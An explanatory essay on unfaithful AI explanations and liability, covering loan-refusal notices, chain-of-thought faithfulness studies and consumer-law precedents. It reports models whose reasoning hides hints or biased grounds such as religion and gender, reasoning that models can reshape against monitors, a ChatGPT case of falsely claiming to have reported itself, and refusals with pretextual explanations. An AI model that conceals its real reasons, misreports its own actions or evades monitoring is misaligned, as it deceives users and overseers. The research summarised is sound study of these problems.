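*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers used the interviews to develop six measures of agreement. Four compare the top factors in two explanations: whether they are the same, have the same rank, push the result in the same direction, or match in both rank and direction. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of factors.

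Suppose one method ranks the hypothetical lender's factors as applications, address, income, and another ranks them as address, applications, income. The two methods agree on which two factors are at the top but not on the rank of either. They order two of the three possible pairs in the same way. Whether this disagreement is serious depends on how the explanation is used. A notice that listed both top factors would be the same under either method, but a chatbot that gave only the top factor would give a different reason under each.

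The researchers applied six explanation methods to data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network that assessed defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about loan applicants, whose records contained 20 factors, compared with seven for defendants. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. However, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images.

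In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, likewise found no established way to resolve them. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can make explanation methods report harmless factors instead of the ones that mattered.

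Disagreement alone does not show that any particular explanation is false. The experts in the *Trivago* case also ranked the same factors differently, because they had measured different things. The FinRegLab results are somewhat reassuring, because the tools with the best fidelity also agreed most. On complex models, pairs of the best SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, compared with 0.3 for LIME tools. When the researchers grouped similar variables into categories such as "loan balance", the figure for the best SHAP tools rose to about 2.3. Even then, two applicants with identical records could still get noticeably different notices from lenders using the same model but different explanation tools.

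*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing how models are trained so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This could make notices more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a lender would still have to test fidelity separately.

Shanklin and colleagues showed that tests of fidelity can disagree too. One common test removes the factors named in an explanation and checks whether the result changes. Another keeps only those factors and checks whether the result stays the same. Suppose the explanation for the hypothetical refusal is "too many recent applications". Giving the refused applicant one application instead of three raises the score to 630, which is enough for approval, so the explanation passes the first test. But a typical approved applicant with three applications would score 640 and still be approved,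 so the explanation fails the second test. "Too many applications and a new address" passes both, because those two facts alone would reduce the typical applicant's score to 610.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, such tests conflict because they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation claims. They sensibly recommend choosing a test according to the explanation's purpose, but this leaves some questions open. For refusal notices, they found good grounds for using a reference near the pass mark, but no clear answer on how to treat factors that matter only in combination.

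### Whether the model itself must be interpretable

Lenders could avoid some of these problems by using models whose reasons they can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could be used in its place. She added that when the data consist of meaningful variables, as credit records do, interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

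In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) also argue that a complete explanation could replace the model. They read US credit law as ruling out any "black box" system whose main factors a lender cannot isolate.

Rudin's first argument is right about complete explanations, but a refusal notice has to give only the principal reasons for one decision. An approximation can get those reasons right even if it is wrong about other applicants or about exact weights, though it is hard to know when it has done so.

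The FinRegLab study gives mixed evidence on her second argument. It measured accuracy as the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. XGBoost scored 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, a gap that a large lender would care about. But some companies supplied their own models, which all scored at least 0.844, and one of these used only 20 variables and a method designed to make it easier to interpret. This suggests that a carefully built, more interpretable model can recover at least part of the difference. Both complex and interpretable models may have improved since the study.

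An interpretable model also does not remove the need to choose a reference applicant. The hypothetical lender's formula is very easy to read, yet it produced three different leading reasons in the table above. In the FinRegLab study, the tools shared fewer than two of their four reasons on average even for the logistic regression, whose weights anyone with access could inspect. Fresz and colleagues add that a model can serve as its own explanation only if it is small enough for people to understand.

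A duty to give accurate reasons therefore does not require an interpretable model. But such a model removes the approximation as a source of error and makes other errors easier to find. A lender that prefers a complex model should have to show that its explanation method reliably identifies the principal reasons. If it cannot, US credit law has much the same effect as the reading by Chung and colleagues, because the lender has no accurate reasons to put in its notices.

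### What a legal standard could require

A law that required the single true reason for every refusal would often be impossible to apply. "Too many recent applications" and "you moved house recently" are both faithful explanations of the hypothetical refusal. A court would have no good basis for punishing a lender that listed the move first after a reasonable comparison.

Other explanations are false on any reasonable measure. If a bank cites "employment stability" and its model does not use that factor, the Shapley calculation above gives the factor zero points whichever reference applicant is used, and changing it would never alter the decision. It is also false for a bank to blame a factor on which the applicant did better than everyone in the comparison group, or to promise that a change would bring approval when it would not. A court could reject all of these explanations without choosing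 between rival theories of fidelity.

"Your income was too low" is less clear-cut, but still hard to defend. An income of 40 thousand would not have caused an otherwise typical application to be rejected, and income ranks as the main factor only if the lender compares the applicant with unusually high earners. A good rule would require lenders to choose their comparison group in advance, give a reason for the choice, and use the same group for everyone. A lender could not then switch to a group of high earners after a complaint to defend its chatbot's answer.

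## Experiments on language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model that refuses a loan can also write out its reasons, but nothing about how the model works guarantees that those reasons match what led to the refusal. In experiments from 2026, an applicant's gender, ethnicity or religion shifted some models' loan and hiring decisions, but the models usually gave other reasons. Models' explanations still carry some information, because they helped outsiders predict the models' decisions in similar cases.

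### Why a model can misdescribe how it got an answer

A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from the text so far. If a user asks why it gave an answer, the model runs the same process again, with its answer now part of the input. Its training data contain many human explanations, so it can write one that fits the answer whether or not the explanation reflects the calculation that produced the answer.

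In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a trace of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described a correct method that it had not used, the one taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

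The reasoning text behind a reasoning display can omit factors that affected the answer, even though it seems more trustworthy because it comes before the answer and can influence it. The original question is still part of the input when the model produces its answer, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. For example, a model could write three paragraphs about a loan applicant's debts and then refuse the loan partly because of the applicant's postcode, which those paragraphs never mention.

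*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes at least three ways that reasoning text can be unfaithful. A model may settle on its answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a human reader cannot see.

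Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 and found that the effect varied substantially between tasks, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse, and that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. A lender that asks its model for reasons only after a complaint may therefore get a different explanation from the one it would have got on the day of the refusal.

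Even researchers often treat reasoning text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such text presented it as a way to interpret the model.

### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues developed an influential test of whether language models' explanations leave out the real reasons for their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and biased the prompts towards particular answers, for instance by making (A) the right answer in every worked example. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote explanations supporting the wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the bias.

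According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this experiment disproved a simple picture in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The experiment did not show that the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study of models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint at the answer, using six kinds of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to the suggested one when given the hint, they concluded that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

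Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning texts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more faithful. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Newer models have produced higher rates. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

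| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning text |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the scoring was more generous, and the model may have changed between tests. Scoring the same 10,276 cases by a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A company could therefore advertise very different figures for the same model, and neither the 25% nor the 39% from 2025 is much of a guide to a chatbot on sale today.

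A customer who sees only the final answer can also miss an influence that the reasoning text discloses. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information, which seems too strong, since the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short.

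Some of the switched answers may also be coincidences, because a model's answer can vary between runs and match the suggested option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. Without a list of options, a model is unlikely to give one particular wrong answer by chance.

Planted hints are also becoming less useful as a test because capable models follow them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model that ignores a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, has no influence to disclose, but it might still omit its real reasons for refusing a loan.

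Consumer assistants often read a customer's emails or browsing history, and omissions can be common when they do. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a vote on resettling refugees. The models also received information about the user's preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and notes. This information came from the user's message or a retrieval tool.

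Gema and colleagues examined answers that followed the user's preference and checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor them. Every model recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed less when given raw material than when given summaries. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

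### Loans, jobs and medical questions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the hypothetical loan refusal. It tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and also covered hiring and university admissions. Another model proposed factors that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ in only one factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it significantly changed the approval rate and the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions.

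One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, giving the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason, and approved the other on the ground that general creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all the applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between versions.

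Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions by roughly 2 or 3 points but usually did not give gender as a reason. Two of Google's Gemma models were also 3 to 4 points more likely to approve applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the edits may have changed more than the intended factor, although a quality check had removed 42% of the proposed factors for that reason.

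These effects are small, so most applicants would have got the same decision either way, and an explanation based on their debts might have been faithful. The experiment also cannot show which refusals religion caused, since models sometimes change their answers by chance. But where religion changed the decision, a notice that gave debts as the reason would conceal a ground that US credit law forbids.

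The method can also miss hidden factors. When the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning, they detected 34 of 40 such biases. A model can also mention a factor without disclosing its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model that discussed demographic factors most openly, sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The test counted this as citing the factor, even if the background had affected the result.

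Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, measured whether models' explanations cite factors in proportion to their effect on the models' answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model still preferred the woman in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

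In their main experiment, the researchers had another model list the factors in each question and edit them one at a time. They collected 50 responses to each version and calculated how much each edit changed the answers. Then they compared these effects with how often the explanations cited each factor. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
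| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores rest on only 30 questions per column. GPT-4o's true score on the social questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86, so the ranking of the models is not reliable. Newer models have also since replaced all three. The individual examples are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which affected the answer much less.

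Explanations for refusing to answer can also be unfaithful. Matton and colleagues asked models which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, was "generally incompetent". The models almost always declined to choose, and the GPT models explained that the evidence was ambiguous. Yet when the researchers removed the information about wealth, leaving the evidence just as ambiguous, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The researchers attribute this to safety training that makes models cautious about social groups. A shop's chatbot might similarly say it lacks information when it is actually refusing because of its developer's safety rules.

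Mayne and colleagues argue in favour of self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases involving patients, employees, bank customers and others. A second model saw the first model's decision in one case and predicted its decision in the other, once with the first model's explanation and once without. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has eliminated 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

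All 18 models' explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11% to about 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, leading all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, chose not to swerve a car when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

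The explanation "Your income was too low" would fail the same test, because people would wrongly predict from it that the lender would approve the applicant if their income were typical.

Much of the benefit in this experiment may come from having any sensible explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had reached the same decision, such as GPT-5's in place of Claude 4.5's. The Claude models' own explanations produced a gain of 30.2%, and the substitutes produced 28.0%. Across the five model families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but that information is a small part of what makes their explanations useful. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas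 to 43% for diabetes cases, so a good result in one field is weak evidence about another.

### When the model needs its written reasoning

Reasoning text is more reliable when the model cannot do the task without it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for difficult work instead of a complete account of the model's thinking. METR repeated the hint experiments with hints that were too complicated for the model to use without writing out its reasoning, and the text almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year.

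Suppose a lender's language model has to work out an applicant's income from a year of irregular payments. If it cannot do this without writing out the steps, the calculation will probably appear in its written reasoning. But that reasoning could still omit the applicant's address, which the model can take into account without writing it down.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this kind of omission. They gave four smaller models difficult medical cases and selected those in which a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so the model could not have known the answer already and justified it afterwards. They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right.

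If a model is right 50% of the time when given a fact and 40% of the time without it, the fact made the difference in at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this calculation, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never mentioned either one. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to be reliable only if the model needs to reason at length in writing about the particular factor. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

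The results from METR and Google DeepMind also become less reassuring as models improve, because stronger models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The hypothetical lender's score takes only a few simple sums, so a current model could probably calculate it without writing anything down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model could do many more tasks without reasoning text than earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also found that the model's reasoning text was substantially harder to monitor and that the model was better at deliberately reshaping it.

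Other developers have reported mixed results. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors' but still readable and informative. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies had published a full set of faithfulness tests, and that their measures differed too much to compare directly. Customers therefore have no common figure for how often leading chatbots display unfaithful reasoning.

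### Training models to report their reasons

Researchers usually do not know the true reasons for a model's decision, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each had a choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five features of the options, such as ceiling height and floor area. In training, the models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. They could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one.

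The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the training, the correlations were about 0.10 and zero, so the trained models were not just guessing.

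Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The researchers note that the best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

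This is encouraging, but a good correlation over hundreds of features does not guarantee that a model will give the right reason for a particular refusal. Suppose a model reported that a loan applicant had lost 20 points on income, 25 on recent credit applications and 30 on address, when the true figures were 20, 40 and 30. The report would be roughly right, but a chatbot that gave only the main reason would name address instead of recent credit applications. The task was also much simpler than most lending or ranking decisions. The models chose between two options with the same five features, and the researchers asked for a number for each feature. A model that reads a whole loan application may respond to tone, spelling or a combination of details that nobody asked about.

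*CRoS* describes a training method that makes reasoning text more faithful. A model's explanations may also need to change when its behaviour does. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves can track later changes in their own behaviour, even though the explanations used in training stay fixed. If a lender updated a model that lacked this ability, the explanations could be accurate only for the old version.

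It is less clear how the models produce accurate reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a preference into a model might also train it to describe that preference, without the model examining its own workings. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models for signs of how they produce these reports. As they trained models on a character's choices, accurate self-reports could emerge without any training on reports. The models also came to represent the preferences at an earlier stage of their processing.

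Models that reported their preferences accurately also used more similar internal processes for deciding and reporting than inaccurate models did. Atkinson and colleagues could measure this similarity without interpreting the report, so the measurement might eventually help identify unfaithful explanations when nobody knows the true reasons. So far they have demonstrated it only for simple preferences they trained into the models. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model from another company usually does not have.

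## Whether presenting a rationale as the system's own reasoning creates liability

No court appears to have decided whether a company is liable for presenting text as its AI system's own reasoning when the text does not match how the system reached its answer. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that American courts did not seem to have decided even a case like the one in Hamm, in which a company's chatbot invented qualifications for the company's directors. Existing law on deception is still fairly clear in some situations. A company takes the greatest risk when it misinforms a customer about which factors determined an important decision. Text under the heading "Thinking" can also mislead if it does not reflect how the system reached its answer, but few users could show that it made any difference to them.

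### Three claims a rationale can convey

Text that accompanies an AI system's answer can convey at least three different claims:

- **Justification:** "Here is an argument for this answer."
- **Factors:** "These factors decided it."
- **Process:** "This text is the process that produced the answer."

A justification is true if its argument holds, however the system reached its answer. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude looks for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The displayed thinking shows three divisions that lead to 21. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the justification is sound even if the model found 21 another way.

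"I declined because your income was too low" is a claim about which factors led to the decision. So is "Why you're seeing this" above a recommended product, because "why" implies a cause. "Good for pet hair" under a vacuum cleaner is only a justification, and it is true as long as the cleaner picks up pet hair.

"Thinking" is more ambiguous. Next to a spinning icon, it means only that the user has to wait, but above several paragraphs of text, it suggests that those paragraphs are the thoughts. Writing the text in the first person and present tense can strengthen this impression. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a user asks for the capital of France. The accompanying text begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question" and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm to the answer. A reader would naturally believe they had watched the model decide how to reply.

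They would have read a summary, because OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning. In February 2025 the company said that the model reviews its raw text, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas (Mezha, 2025). Anthropic showed users its own model's raw text that month but no longer does. It now tells developers in its guide that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought" and that a different model writes the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes the displayed text as summaries, which "offer insights into the model's internal reasoning process".

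A claim about process can therefore be wrong because the raw reasoning may omit something that affected the answer, or because the summary may omit something that was in the raw reasoning. If the raw reasoning mentioned a decisive factor in 70% of cases and the summary kept 90% of those mentions, users would see the factor in only 63% of cases. Anthropic tells developers that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of the model's thinking. If it made that claim to consumers, it would be expected to have evidence under US advertising law.

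### False reasons for correct answers

A company may not be able to defend a false rationale by arguing that it misleads nobody if the answer is right. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *FTC v Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). A television commercial showed what looked like proof that a shaving cream could soften sandpaper enough to shave it, but viewers saw loose sand on plexiglass. The Court held that the commercial was deceptive even if the cream really could shave sandpaper, because viewers believed they were seeing the proof for themselves.

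The Court allowed props that an advertiser does not offer as proof of anything, such as mashed potato used in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights. For reasoning displays, a similar line would separate text that shows the system is busy from text that a company invites users to treat as evidence. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its first visible reasoning, came close to such an invitation. It listed "Trust" as the first benefit and said that observing Claude's thinking made its answers easier to understand and check.

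The precedent does not fit perfectly, because Colgate's advertisers staged their scene, whereas a summary of reasoning comes from text the model really produced. The commercial was also meant to win new customers, and many people see a reasoning display only after they have subscribed. But the Court's logic seems right for AI products, because users often cannot tell whether an answer is correct and rely on the explanation to decide. If someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, the display might describe a check of a drug interaction database that the chatbot never opened. Even if the answer is right, the user now has a false reason to trust the next one, which may be wrong.

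### What users believe about explanations

Deception depends on how reasonable consumers understand a statement, so experiments on users are relevant evidence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

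The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
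| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column matters most for liability. People found a different model's argument more helpful than the AI's own reasoning for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They seem to have mistaken a justification for an account of the process, and a misleading display would encourage the same mistake.

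The evidence on trust is weaker. Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their participants accepted wrong answers about as often with the reasoning (54.0%) as without it (54.2%). The one-sided argument raised that rate to 58.0%, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not. However, people who already believed an answer may have rated its reasoning more generously.

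Other researchers have tested "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no real information, such as "we chose this because it suits you". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several of these experiments, and their results conflict. In one, empty explanations for healthy choices changed trust as much as real ones did. In another, they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In two others, empty explanations improved people's opinion of a decision only if those people thought a human had made it.

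*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning contained deliberate errors. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that adding an explanation in any of the three formats it tested increased trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), however, found that neither faithful nor random explanations increased the trust people reported, and that explanations reduced trust in the most accurate system.

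Together, these experiments support the claim that people are poor at telling a real account of a system's reasoning from an invented one. They do not establish that every explanation will increase trust. Palod and colleagues also did not ask what people take a label such as "Thinking" to mean, so a regulator would probably need to survey the product's users.

Even technically skilled users can misread these displays. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching session logs from Anthropic's coding tool for "the model's own reasoning" and finding an encrypted block with no readable text. McCanna looked at the documentation only after that, and learned that the product displays summaries. This is one anecdote, but a shopper is less likely than a programmer to read developer documentation.

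### Acting on a reason or only glancing at it

A false rationale must also be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice. The refused loan applicant has a strong argument for materiality, because being given the wrong reason can delay a new application. But someone who asks for the capital of France and reads the text under "Thinking" will probably do nothing differently, whatever it contains.

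Companies can point out that most users don't read the model's displayed thinking. In a 2026 forum comment, bcherny, a member of the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, explained that the tool had begun hiding the thinking because "most people don't look at it". But the people who do look may be the ones checking something important. An accountant might read the display to decide whether to verify a tax calculation. If it includes a careful analysis of an exemption, the accountant may skip the check.

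The display can also matter to people who rarely open it. A customer might choose a chatbot because its maker advertises that users can see how it thinks. If the displayed text does not show that, the company has misdescribed a feature of the product, and the false claim may have affected the purchase.

### The chatbot that claimed to have reported itself

A chatbot can make false statements about its actions as well as its reasons. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian, asked ChatGPT a simple maths question for his son. Over the next three weeks the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a formula that could cause a global disaster. When he began to doubt this, he demanded that it report itself to its developer, OpenAI.

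According to Futurism, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review" and that OpenAI's safety teams would examine the session. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the full conversation and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged it (Fortune, 2025). The chatbot had no way to trigger a human review, and it could not see whether any automatic system had raised a flag.

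The case shows how a false account of a system's own conduct could meet the test for deception. No one had to examine the model's calculations to prove the account false, because OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT has a reporting function. The statement was also plainly important to someone in distress, because a person who believes a safety team is about to step in may wait for it instead of seeking help elsewhere.

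CTV News reports that Brooks has sued OpenAI. No court appears to have ruled on the false reports. Even if a court found them deceptive, Brooks might struggle to prove how much of his harm they caused, because his delusions began before the reports, which came three weeks into the conversation.

### Defences and replies

Puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable customer would take literally, is generally lawful. "Our most thoughtful assistant yet" is an example. A company might argue that the label "Thinking" is also puffery because everyone knows it is a metaphor, but that argument is weakened because users can believe that the text on the screen produced the answer without believing that software has a mind. A stated reason such as "Your income was too low" is not vague. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a Delaware court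 refused to treat claims about a supposedly working AI product as mere puffery. That case concerned investors, who can sue for fraud under different rules from consumers.

When Anthropic introduced visible thinking, it warned that it did not "know for certain" whether the text "truly represents what's going on in the model's mind", and that models often make decisions based on factors they do not mention. The warning was unusually candid, but people who use Claude through another company's product may never see it. Anthropic's current guide also advises developers who want "to see the model's reasoning" to read the thinking blocks, which contain only a summary.

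After *Trivago*, a safer caveat would be a prominent sentence next to the display: "This is a summary and may leave out factors that affected the answer." The company would then no longer be claiming to show the full process. But no disclaimer could release a lender from a statutory duty to give accurate reasons.

A company may argue that nobody wrote or could have predicted its chatbot's false statement. That argument would not have helped the company in Hamm, which, according to CMS, was responsible even if it had programmed its chatbot only with correct data. In the United States, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit in July 2026 over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot, calling it "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal (2026)).

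English law may be less settled. Mary Young writes in *When chatbots mislead* (2026) that autonomous systems challenge traditional principles of misrepresentation, which depend on human intention and agency. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, has been consulting since January 2026 on how existing law applies to harm from AI. But the difficulty over intention and agency affects only the words the model generates, not the label "Thinking", which people at the company chose and which appears in every conversation. They can also measure how often the text under that label omits important factors, even if they cannot predict any particular omission.

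The most serious defence against liability is that it could lead companies to explain less, which might leave users worse off because even imperfect explanations can help people predict what a model will do. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues instead that liability is one of the public's most important ways to demand accuracy.

The risk seems manageable. A company can relabel a display much more cheaply than it can redesign its model, and an honest label preserves whatever value the text has. Where a law requires an explanation, the company must provide one anyway. Firms have also been showing less for other reasons. Anthropic's newest models return no thinking text unless developers request it. The company says it omits this text for speed, and cites preventing misuse as a reason for withholding the raw text.

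### When a company has published evidence against itself

A company cannot easily claim ignorance if its own researchers have shown that its models' reasoning text is often unfaithful. Anthropic published such experiments in 2025 and described the findings as "negative results". According to VentureBeat, it also wrote that there was "no specific reason" why the text must accurately reflect the true reasoning process.

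A company can usually break consumer law without knowing that its claim is false. Research showing that a model's stated rationale is not its actual process therefore matters more for the size of a penalty than for whether the company broke the law. In a negligence claim, such research helps to prove that the company could have foreseen the error. It could also support a claim of deliberate deception, if the company kept presenting the rationale as the model's actual process after its own researchers had found otherwise. One business owner has sued OpenAI for negligent and intentional misrepresentation of ChatGPT's capabilities, over legal advice that she says was faulty. According to the Daily Journal, she claims that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that paying users would rely on its output. No court has yet accepted these allegations.

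Publication also helps the company, because it is hard to accuse a firm of concealing a problem it announced. But few consumers will read a research paper, so publishing one does not serve as a warning to them. A company that explains the problem to researchers and then tells customers "See exactly how our AI thinks" would be in a worse position than one that gave both groups the same caveat.

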